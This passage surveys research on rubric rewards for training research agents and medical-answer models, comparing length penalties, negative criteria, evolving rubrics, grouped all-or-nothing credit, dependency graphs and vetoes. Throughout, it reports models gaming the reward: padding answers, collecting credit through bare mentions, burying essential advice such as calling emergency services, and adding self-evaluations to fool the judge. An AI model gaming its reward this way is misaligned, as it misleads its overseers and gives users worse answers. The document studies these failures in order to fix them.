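Superficial breadth is different because a brief mention earns more credit per word than almost anything else in a report. In the bus example, a 20-word sentence on battery disposal has a 0.6 chance of earning 0.1, for an expected gain of 0.06. A 200-word analysis of winter range that satisfies one criterion would gain 0.1.

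If we add a penalty of 0.001 per word, it deducts 0.02 for the sentence on battery disposal, which is still worth including. It deducts 0.2 for the analysis of winter range, twice the credit the analysis earns. Cutting the analysis to a 20-word mention reduces the penalty by 0.18 and the expected rubric credit by 0.04. The model therefore scores best by keeping every subtopic and removing the analysis.

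A harsher penalty does not solve this. To make the sentence on battery disposal lower the score, the penalty would have to exceed 0.003 per word, which would deduct over 0.6 for the analysis of winter range. The TREC allowance creates a similar incentive, since a fact earns the same 100 characters whether the answer explains it or only names it.

The same rate also allows fewer words per criterion when a rubric has more criteria. Suppose the penalty is a milder 0.02 per 100 words and all criteria have equal weight. With 20 criteria, the fewest for any task in the benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, each is worth 0.05, so a report can use up to 250 words on one before the penalty exceeds the gain. With 43, the most for any task, the limit is about 116 words. With 306, the average in *DRBench Pro*, it is about 16. A trainer could scale the rate to the number of criteria, but that number partly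 reflects how finely the rubric's author divided the requirements, not how much space the answer needs.

The timing of a length limit also seems to matter. Yuan and colleagues inserted a running word count into the text as the model wrote. On short factual answers from one model, this cut the average length error from 8.7 to 2.7 per cent, but a judge's quality rating fell from 4.45 to 4.28 out of 5. When the model wrote a full answer first and then rewrote it to the required length, the error was 4.5 per cent and the rating was 4.54. These are small differences on answers of 100 to 300 words, and the researchers did not train the model with a length penalty. Still, a model with a complete draft can compare its parts before deciding what to cut. A penalty based only on word count does not favour cutting the least useful part, unless the rubric or judge can identify that part.

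## The view that rubrics leave out what to avoid

A rubric could separate useful paragraphs from useless ones, which a word count cannot do, if its criteria described bad paragraphs. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that rubrics seldom describe faults because faults are harder to list in advance than facts. Most of the weight therefore goes to things to include, so training rewards the model for additions and rarely penalizes them. The evidence for this imbalance comes from single medical answers, while most of the proposed penalties come from work on research reports.

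### Why inclusions are easier to list

Whoever writes the bus rubric can ask for the purchase price, winter range and grid connection before seeing any report. To list faults in the same detail, they would have to foresee that one report would confuse two charging standards and another would devote a page to the history of trolleybuses.

Criteria about content do protect against some errors. A report that states the wrong purchase price fails a criterion that requires the right one. But that criterion doesn't cover the report's other claims, and a longer report contains more of them.

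A model that can't see the rubric also has to guess what is on it. Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the starting model the criteria for each medical question. They counted a criterion as met only if all three evaluation judges agreed. The answers earned about 75 per cent of the available credit, compared with 25 per cent when the model was given only the question, so the list let it supply about two-thirds of what it had been missing. Without the list, the model can raise its score by mentioning more things that might be on it, and if wrong guesses aren't penalised, there is little to stop it from adding more.

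### How the weight divides

The researchers used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria, written for 500 medical questions, by what the judge has to check. The table also shows how often answers met the criteria of each type before and after training with the more accurate judge.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
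| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids particular content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

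The remaining 1.1 per cent of the weight fitted neither group. HealthBench is less lopsided, with 76.1 per cent of its weight on presence and 22.5 per cent on absence.

The exact split depends on how the criteria are labelled. One style criterion, for example, asks for clear, jargon-free language, which arguably makes it an absence criterion. But even if every style criterion were counted that way, presence criteria would still have about 79 per cent of the weight and absence criteria about 20.

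A rubric weighted toward presence criteria may still be a good one, since people ask medical questions mainly to get information. But it limits how many points a model can gain by avoiding faults. The starting model already met about half of the absence criteria, and meeting the rest would have added only about 4 points to a score out of 100, compared with about 65 for meeting all the remaining presence criteria.

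### What changed during training

Presence criteria produced almost all of the 13.5-point rise in the rubric score. Safety disclaimers had 8.4 per cent of the weight but produced more than a fifth of the rise, probably because one standard sentence about seeing a doctor suits many questions. The judges who rated answers without the rubric did not find the trained model any safer.

After training, answers met the criteria that forbid errors slightly more often, even though they contained more false claims and the rubric-free judges rated them as less accurate. The small rise could be due to chance, because these criteria have little weight and may not appear in every rubric. They are also harder to check than criteria that require content. A judge can confirm that an answer mentions a side effect by finding one sentence, but it has to check every claim to confirm that there are no errors.

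Among answers to the same question, length correlated at +0.525 with the share of presence criteria met and at −0.005 with the share of absence criteria met. This fits the view that presence criteria encourage length, but the second figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The share of absence criteria met barely changed while length grew through most of the run, so the two were unlikely to correlate strongly whatever the cause.

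Mahmoud and colleagues claim only a correlation. To show that missing penalties cause bloated answers, someone would have to train the same model with more weight on absence criteria, or add new negative criteria, and compare the results. They leave both experiments to future work.

HealthBench cannot replace that test, because the researchers trained the model on the other, more lopsided collection. Answers to HealthBench questions deteriorated less, which the researchers consider consistent with its more balanced rubrics. But those rubrics had no influence on how the model learned to write, so something else, such as the type of question, must explain the smaller deterioration. The share of criteria met followed a similar pattern on HealthBench, rising from 40.6 to 49.3 per cent for presence and staying at about 71 per cent for absence.

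### Negative criteria

The most direct remedy is to add criteria that deduct points for faults. The training rubrics in the medical experiment had no negative weights, but some criteria gave credit for avoiding a fault, such as inventing eligibility rules. Under GRPO, this has the same effect as deducting points for the fault, so turning these criteria into deductions would make no difference. The rubrics would need to cover more faults or give them more weight.

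Deductions can lower a score substantially. Shao and colleagues tested ASearcher, a search agent trained mainly on short factual questions, on HealthBench. It scored −13.0 because it lost more points for its faults than it gained for what it got right.

A rubric author also doesn't have to foresee every fault individually. The grading instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues gave their judges use "Is overly verbose" as an example of a negative criterion, which could apply to any answer. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite He and colleagues, who found that models added long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge and proposed criteria to counter this.

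With general criteria, the judge has the difficult job of deciding how much padding is too much. If each criterion is marked only as met or unmet, a report with one unnecessary paragraph could also lose as many points as a report with ten, and once a report has incurred the deduction, further padding carries no extra penalty.

Giving too much weight to the absence of faults would cause the opposite problem, because a blank page contains no errors or digressions. If half the rubric's weight rewarded avoiding faults, a blank page would score 50 per cent. On a hard question where every real attempt scored less than that, GRPO would reinforce the blank page.

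### Counting irrelevant paragraphs

Another approach is to charge for each irrelevant paragraph. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of questions about computer science research, does this with a measure called answer precision. It belongs to *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of tests for AI research agents. As Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, explain, the judge reads the full report and flags every irrelevant paragraph. The score is

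$$P = \frac{\text{paragraphs that directly address the question}}{\text{all paragraphs}}$$

The benchmark averages this score with the share of required points covered and two measures of citation quality. Hwang and colleagues included it because they found, when they examined early reports, that agents strayed off topic more often than they made things up.

Here the penalty does grow with padding. If a bus report has ten relevant paragraphs and the agent adds three irrelevant ones, precision falls from 1 to 0.77. Coverage and precision count equally in the average, so this loss of 0.23 would outweigh the expected coverage gain of 0.18 from the three added sentences in the earlier example.

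But those sentences were about the grid connection, driver training and battery disposal, all of which matter to a council choosing buses. A judge should count them as relevant, however little information they contain. Precision would then stay at 1, and the additions would still raise the score. The measure therefore penalises digressions but not shallow coverage of relevant topics.

Length can also dilute the penalty. A report with two irrelevant paragraphs out of ten has a precision of 0.8. If the agent adds ten relevant paragraphs and keeps the two irrelevant ones, precision rises to 0.9.

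Hwang and colleagues checked answer precision against the opinions of five experts. For each pair of reports, they compared its result with the experts' overall preference, which could be a tie. The two agreed 34.5 per cent of the time, about what random guessing among three outcomes would achieve. Coverage agreed with the experts 47.3 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time.

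Experts may have preferred a report for reasons unrelated to relevance, so a fairer test is to have them flag irrelevant passages. When they did, agreement rose to 43.3 per cent on questions in or near their field and 54.7 per cent on questions they had written. These figures come from only 60 and 75 pairs of reports.

The researchers then asked the experts to review their disagreements with the judge about relevance. The experts insisted on their own answer only 15 to 17 per cent of the time. Otherwise they switched to the judge's answer or accepted it as a reasonable alternative. Experts reviewing questions they had written seldom switched and more often called the difference subjective. A trainer who used this measure as a reward would therefore rely on a judgement that specialists often consider subjective.

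### Comparing paragraphs in pairs

Answer precision also doesn't detect repetition, because a second copy of the cost comparison addresses the question just as well as the first. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* argues that judges often miss overlap when they read a whole report at once. Its redundancy score compares two paragraphs at a time instead.

The researchers split a report into paragraphs and set aside the first and last, since an introduction or conclusion can reasonably repeat other material. They then pair up the rest, and a judge scores each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means no overlap. The redundancy score is the average over all pairs:

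$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the score of pair $k$. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of paragraphs, so the researchers compared at most 30 pairs per report. They tested four commercial agents on 100 questions.

| Agent | Average length (tokens) | Redundancy score (higher means less repetition) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 |
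| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 |

The shortest reports had the least repetition and the longest had the most. Qwen and OpenAI had nearly the same score, although their reports differed in length by almost 1,500 tokens. With only four agents, the table cannot show how much of the repetition is due to length.

The judge's redundancy scores differed from three human experts' average scores by 0.31 points, compared with 0.72 for quality ratings. However, the researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions to match the experts on the same 120 reports, so agreement could be lower on new ones.

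Averaging over pairs can hide a lot of repetition. Suppose a report has 20 middle paragraphs, but only ten are distinct and each appears twice. Only 10 of the 190 pairs are duplicates. If those score 0 and all the others score 4, the average is 3.79, which is better than Perplexity's score even though half the paragraphs are redundant. Gemini's low score probably reflects partial overlap between many paragraphs rather than a few exact copies.

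The measure also favours breadth. Three paragraphs that examine winter range from different angles might overlap slightly and lose points, while three thin paragraphs on noise, resale value and driver training would not overlap. Adding this score to a coverage reward could therefore reduce repetition but encourage superficial breadth.

### Writing new criteria during training

Shao and colleagues' method for training DR Tulu doesn't require anyone to predict faults in advance. A language model writes new criteria during training, after it is given the agent's output.

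Before training, the system searches the web for each question and gives the results to the rubric-writing model, which writes an initial set of criteria that stay in use throughout training. At each training step, the agent researches a question and writes several reports. The rubric-writing model receives all of them, along with the search results and the existing criteria, and looks for differences in quality that the existing criteria miss. It can write positive criteria for strengths or newly discovered facts and negative ones for faults. It is instructed to write one to five new criteria, or none if the existing ones are sufficient, and to reserve negative criteria for clear mistakes.

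The judge then scores the reports on both the initial and the newer criteria, and GRPO updates the agent. Afterwards, the system calculates the standard deviation of the reports' scores on each newer criterion. It drops any criterion on which all the reports scored the same and keeps those with the largest standard deviations, up to a fixed number.

Suppose four bus reports receive these verdicts on four of the newer criteria.

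| Criterion | Verdicts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the purchase price | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Explains the grid upgrade | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Adds irrelevant cited facts (negative) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.43 |
| Compares maintenance costs | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.22 |

If there is room for two criteria, the system keeps the one on the grid upgrade and the one on irrelevant facts. It drops the one on the purchase price because every report already includes the price, so that criterion could no longer affect which report GRPO reinforces.

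The negative criterion in this example addresses the trick of following an overlong paragraph with irrelevant cited statements. This works because DR Tulu's separate citation reward marks each claim on how well its sources support it, and the average mark makes up 60 per cent of that reward. If ten claims average 0.5, adding ten irrelevant but fully supported ones raises the average to 0.75 and the citation reward by 0.15. Even an uncited statement gets full marks if the judge decides it doesn't need a source. Copying text word for word from a source can also score well on citations, and Shao and colleagues say negative criteria can identify and suppress this too.

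They demonstrate the method on a single question. A small model wrote, from memory, a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a language model consults documents before answering. The initial rubric's only criterion asked for the first paper that proposed the technique. During training, some answers included Python code, which the fixed rubric did nothing to discourage. When the rubric could evolve, it gained negative criteria against irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained such code. The method can therefore catch a fault nobody predicted, but stray code is much easier to spot than a gradual increase in padding.

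### How much the new criteria helped

Shao and colleagues compared three runs, each with a different kind of fixed rubric. One was the 500-step run on criteria written without searching. The table gives the scores on four benchmarks of long answers and reports.

| Training rubric | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
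| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Written for each question without searching | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Written for each question after searching | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The rubrics written after searching did best on average, but most of the gain came from ScholarQA-CS2. Half of that benchmark's score depends on citations, so better citations could explain much of the improvement. On the other three benchmarks, scores with these rubrics were about the same or slightly lower.

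In a separate comparison, removing the evolving criteria and keeping only the initial search-based ones lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. But the evolving criteria are both positive and negative, and Shao and colleagues did not report a run that removed only the negative ones. The improvement could have come entirely from positive criteria based on facts the agent had found.

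The full training run is more encouraging. On ScholarQA-CS2, DR Tulu's coverage rose from 81.4 to 89.6 while its answer precision rose from 91.0 to 95.4, which means the share of irrelevant paragraphs fell by about half, from 9.0 to 4.6 per cent. Training on a coverage reward therefore does not have to make reports less relevant. However, these results don't show that the negative criteria were responsible, and answer precision does not measure repetition or thin coverage of relevant subtopics.

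### Late detection and offsetting gains

A fault has to appear in a report before the rubric-writing model can write a criterion against it. In DR Tulu, the delay between the two can be short, because a new criterion applies immediately to the reports that prompted it. But the model may not detect a fault while it is rare, and training can reinforce the fault in the meantime.

If every report has the fault, comparing them no longer reveals it. If all four bus reports are twice as long as the council needs, a negative criterion for excessive length gets the same verdict on each, so the system drops it. Keeping the criterion would not help, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within the group. The method is therefore best at catching faults that only some reports have, and gradual growth in length may not create such a difference.

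A deduction can also fail because an additive reward lets the model earn the points back elsewhere. In the bus example, a single deduction of weight −2 for passing mentions was just enough to outweigh the expected gain from three added sentences. But if the model adds a sentence on each of the report's five missing subtopics, the expected gain is 0.30 and the deduction is still 0.20, so the score rises by 0.10.

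A weight of −4 would prevent this in the bus rubric, because there are only five subtopics to add. A rubric with 40 criteria could leave many more to add, and a negative weight large enough to outweigh them all would sharply lower a good report's score if the judge applied it by mistake.

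## The view that adding up separate criteria is at fault

Coverage rewards add up scores on separate criteria, so a model can make up for a deduction or a missed essential point by earning points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that this is the main weakness of such rewards. Its evidence comes from single answers, mainly to medical questions, but research agents train on rewards that are added up in a similar way.

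### Easy points in place of the essential one

Suppose a model satisfies criterion $i$, which has weight $w_i$, with probability $p_i$. If all the weights are positive, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ by ten percentage points always adds the same amount, however hard the criterion is and whatever else the answer gets right. Deciding whether a patient needs an ambulance takes clinical reasoning that a small model does not reliably have, while reminding the patient to drink water takes almost none. If both criteria have the same weight, the model earns as much for the reminder as for the decision, even though the reminder is much easier to learn.

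A heavier weight on the decision increases the penalty for missing it, but the model can still make up the lost points by covering minor items. If the decision has a weight of 10 and each minor item has a weight of 2, five minor items are enough.

Rubric writers often intend something stricter than a weighted sum. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which trains models on rubric scores, defines an "Essential" criterion in its rubric-writing instructions as one that invalidates the response if left out. In a weighted sum, leaving it out only lowers the score by that criterion's share of the weight.

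### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

To test the argument, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions from RubricHub, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used. They trained it with GRPO, using an ordinary weighted sum of the rubric criteria as the reward, then scored its answers to HealthBench questions for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on for judging whether the answer makes the right decision for this user. The training reward did not include the physicians' criteria.

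Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and the average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. With an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, appropriateness on 300 test questions dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

One test question was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question. The first requires the model to refer the user to emergency care without being so wordy or indirect that it distracts them from seeking help. The second requires it either to find out the missing details that determine how urgent the case is or to explain what to do in each likely situation.

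A reply can contain the right advice and still fail the first criterion. In another case, the trained model told the user to call 911, but only after 2,165 characters. On 44 to 46 per cent of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the trained model's answer but the main evaluation judge failed it. The figure for the starting model was 27.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that the key decision may often be present but buried. Burying a decision differs from missing it and collecting easy points instead. No criterion forbids burying it, as the view that rubrics leave out faults would predict.

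### Measuring the incentive before training

The edits to the starting model's clinical answers, described earlier, measure the incentive directly. Naming an item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9. Both changes are smaller than the 1.1-point increase from a paraphrase with the same meaning. If the effects add up, an answer that drops the key advice and names one more item without analysing it gains about six points.

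The needless test is weak evidence against adding up criteria. It loses no points because the rubric has no criterion for it, and combining the same criteria differently would not add one. The 7.3 points for a bare name are stronger evidence, since they show how little a model has to write to earn credit on a criterion the rubric does have.

### Giving credit only for complete groups

The remedy, ProRubric, treats a medical consultation as a series of phases, such as ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow these phases. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group:

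$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the sum of their weights, ignoring minus signs. The verdict $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. For a criterion that describes a fault, complying means avoiding the fault. Because the formula multiplies the verdicts within a group, a single 0 removes the credit for the whole group.

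Suppose a rubric has two groups of three equally weighted criteria. An answer that meets two criteria in each group scores 4/6, or 0.67, under a sum and 0 under the grouped reward. An answer that meets all three criteria in one group and none in the other scores 0.5 under both.

The value of improving on one criterion now depends on the rest of its group. If the model meets each of the other two independently with probability 0.9, the expected reward rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.41, per unit increase in the probability of meeting the third. If the other two probabilities are 0.2, the rate is only 0.02. Under a sum, it is always 0.17.

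This discourages scattered mentions only if the criteria are grouped suitably. The report covers five of the ten bus subtopics. If the five missing ones form their own group, adding a sentence on each of three does not raise the expected score, and adding a sentence on each of the five raises it by only 0.04, compared with 0.30 under a sum. But if each missing subtopic shares a group with one that the report already covers, each new sentence could complete a group, and three of them would raise the expected score by 0.36, twice as much as under a sum.

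The researchers add a failure clause to each group. An answer that meets the clause loses all credit for that group, however good the rest is. One training question came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. The first group covers recognising the emergency, and an answer fails it by presenting the situation as non-urgent. The third covers the examination and tests, and an answer fails it by leaving out scans of both regions.

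ProRubric stops easy criteria from making up for a failed essential one in the same group, but it still adds the groups' rewards together, so the other groups can make up for one that fails. An answer that failed to send this patient for urgent care but completed the other three groups would score 174/233, or 0.75.

During training, the judge reads a rewritten paragraph for each group, including its failure clause, and returns one verdict. It doesn't calculate the product in the formula, so the strictness depends on how carefully it applies the paragraph.

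### The same criteria without the sum

Rewriting the criteria could improve the results even if grouping them doesn't. The researchers therefore trained some models on the criteria as originally worded, either sorted into ProRubric's groups or kept in one list, for which the judge gave a single overall score from 1 to 10. The table shows averages over three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model.

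| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Original wording, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original wording, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
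| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. All three runs that grouped the original criteria did better than all three that summed them. The difference between grouping and ProRubric is less certain because the scores of their runs overlap. In separate tests, limiting length, reweighting the criteria or keeping the model close to its starting point did not produce a similar recovery while the model was still learning.

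The researchers conclude only that scoring each criterion separately and summing the scores causes the damage. The results do not show that all-or-nothing credit is best. An overall score worked as well as ProRubric, even though a judge giving one can offset weaknesses with strengths, and partial credit made little difference. In the strictest version, which used a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the GRPO groups, so the model learned nothing from them.

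The edits made before training only partly support this conclusion. With the original criteria in groups, naming an item changed the reward by −0.3 points instead of +7.3, which supports the claim that grouping stops rewarding brief mentions. The evidence that grouping protects essential advice is weaker, because deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points, or 2.2 under ProRubric. The starting model may have seldom completed the relevant group, and so usually had no credit to lose.

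DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and scored the finished answers, which could have favoured the method. When the researchers had another model write the groups for one run, appropriateness was 38.1 instead of 39.8. When they had GPT-5.6-luna score the answers, the starting model got 33.7, the model trained on the sum 14.4, ProRubric 20.3 and the grouped original criteria 22.4. These scores also showed a benefit from grouping, but no further benefit from rewriting the criteria.

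Another experiment supports the view that rubrics leave out what to avoid. The researchers added a criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it did from grouping the original criteria, and coverage did not fall. With ProRubric, it rose from 36.8 to 43.1, so the two remedies worked better together than either did alone. The test was a favourable one, because the added criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight and required nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria.

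### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The researchers trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. To compare the three subjects, they scored 200 answers in each on four general criteria: addressing the main request first, fitting the user's situation, avoiding redundant material and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how the scores changed from those of the starting model, and how two edits to the starting model's answers changed the summed reward.

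| Subject | Change after training on the sum | Change after training on ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Of the two edits, naming an item without analysing it is a form of superficial breadth, while adding correct, relevant material that nobody requested is closer to length inflation. Medical rubrics rewarded both, and medicine had the largest fall. Science rubrics often require a specific derivation rather than just a name, so 195 of the 300 naming edits in science left the reward unchanged. Science answers could still gain points by growing longer with real content.

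In dialogue, as in medicine, keeping the original criteria and asking for one overall score recovered most of what ProRubric did. In science, no version with the original wording recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 on average. Rewriting the criteria without grouping them also helped little. The researchers suggest that a long list of demanding requirements overburdens the judge, so in science both the grouping and the wording matter.

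The improvement in writing remains unexplained. The rubrics also differ by subject, with about 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 in the others. Four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the task.

Whether the longer science answers were worse also depends on what readers value. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave them lower scores on the four criteria, mostly for redundancy. But when it compared whole answers without a rubric, it chose the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs because it gave more weight to completeness than to brevity. GPT-5.6-luna chose the starting model's answer in about 90 per cent of the pairs in which it picked a winner. Readers of research reports may also differ, since they may want either a complete survey or a quick decision.

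### Where the sum still does better

ProRubric reduces the damage, but most of it remains. Medical answers still average 9,800 characters, more than three times the starting model's length, and score 17 points lower than the starting model's on appropriateness. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's medical answers over the starting model's in about two-thirds of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the starting model's in 80 per cent.

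Adding up the criteria did better than ProRubric on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions and the test closest to a research report. The summed reward scored 62.9 to ProRubric's 61.1 with the smaller model and 65.8 to 64.9 with the larger one. The gap is small, and the scores were equal in one of the smaller model's three runs. ProRubric tended to summarise the main methods in a field and leave out niche ones that the model trained on the summed reward listed. ResearchQA measures coverage, so it would reward a list of niche methods whether or not the list helped a reader.

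Some training rewards for research agents would allow the same kind of compensation. The training method in *Dr.Credit* (2026) bases 70 per cent of the reward on the rubric, 15 per cent on citations, and 5 per cent each on format, number of searches and report length. The length part rises steadily as the report grows, up to a cap. With 20 equally weighted criteria, meeting one in full adds 0.035 to the reward. Growing from nothing to the cap adds 0.05, which more than makes up for missing one criterion.

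A research agent's judge might give less credit for a bare name than the medical judge does. Zhu and colleagues tell their judge not to reward a report for merely mentioning related topics, and they give it the supporting evidence for each factual criterion. Their rubrics also include criteria that require a comparison, synthesis or conclusion. The edit test would show how well these precautions work, but the researchers ran it on short answers, not cited reports.

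To evaluate reports, Huang and colleagues keep each criterion's place in a tree of related topics and combine the verdicts from the bottom up, rather than adding them in a flat sum. Experts' rankings of reports matched this score better than they matched the share of criteria met. This is direct evidence from research reports that the way criteria are combined matters, although Huang and colleagues did not train an agent on the score.

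### Making credit depend on other criteria

A less drastic approach than grouping is to discount a criterion when something it depends on is missing. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, give the example of credit for using evidence, which should shrink if the facts are wrong. For each question, a model draws a graph of such dependencies before training. The reward then replaces the judge's score $p_i$ for criterion $i$ with

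$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

where the product runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on. $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if criterion $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if criterion $i$ applies only when $j$ holds.

Suppose a judge gives a bus report 0.9 for its charging schedule but 0.1 for the depot's power supply, which the report gets wrong. If the power supply is a strong prerequisite for the schedule, the schedule's score falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25, so the report no longer gets nearly full credit for a plan based on a false figure.

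The researchers trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. With the dependency graph instead of a sum, the first model's average score rose from 66.4 to 72.6 and the second's from 66.6 to 73.9. A graph with randomly rearranged links did slightly worse than the sum on the medical questions, so the benefit depends on getting the dependencies right. Keeping the sum but writing the same conditions into the criteria gave about half of the improvement.

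Removing all credit when a prerequisite failed did worse than the sum, with averages of 64.0 and 64.1. All-or-nothing groups succeeded in ProRubric, but its judge reads a whole group and gives a single verdict. With strict prerequisites, one mistaken verdict can erase credit for several other criteria that the judge assessed correctly. ProRubric did about as well with partial credit, so neither study shows an advantage for strictness itself.

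### Vetoes

A veto sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails a particular requirement. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out banking tasks, uses

$$R = G\,\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $v_i$ is the verdict on criterion $i$, and $G$ is 1 if the agent meets every mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise. If the purchase price were mandatory, a bus report that met the other nine criteria but omitted the price would score 0 instead of 0.9.

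*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to questions about images. The reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The resulting model scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than one trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The researchers also changed several other parts of the reward, so the improvement can't be attributed to this rule alone.

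Vetoes can also enforce prohibitions. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also concerns images, removes the credit for both the answer and the positive criteria when a pitfall such as a hallucinated object is confirmed. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds prohibitions during training. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the answer has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition. Any answer that breaks a prohibition scores zero. Meeting other criteria cannot make up for a veto, as it can for an ordinary negative weight. But an answer vetoed by mistake loses just as much, and if every answer in a GRPO group triggers the veto, they all score zero and provide no training signal.

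### Changing the sum without replacing it

Other methods keep the sum but make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a question, so that no single criterion can reward a habit at every step. Late in training, a stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter model trained with about half the criteria left out 30.1 on difficult HealthBench questions, compared with 28.2 without the method, and 57.4 on ResearchQA, compared with 50.4. Scores still fell after their peak, by 16.4 points on ResearchQA compared with 21.5 without the method. Meeting an easy criterion can still make up for failing an essential one when both are kept, and sometimes the essential one is left out.

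Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, sort criteria into five classes and train on one class at a time. While the model trains on accuracy, gains in completeness cannot make up for its errors. This method raised HealthBench scores at all four model sizes, for example from 0.690 to 0.716 for a 4-billion-parameter model. They measured success with the same kind of rubric used in training, so the results do not show whether the answers also became more appropriate.

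Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. They treat each criterion as an exam question with its own difficulty and power to separate good answers from poor ones, then estimate the overall quality that best explains all the verdicts. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards. In one training run per method, the average share of criteria met was 1.7 percentage points higher than when the reward was a sum. But the method assumes that better answers are always more likely to meet each criterion. Thin mentions violate that assumption if they satisfy more criteria while making the answer worse.

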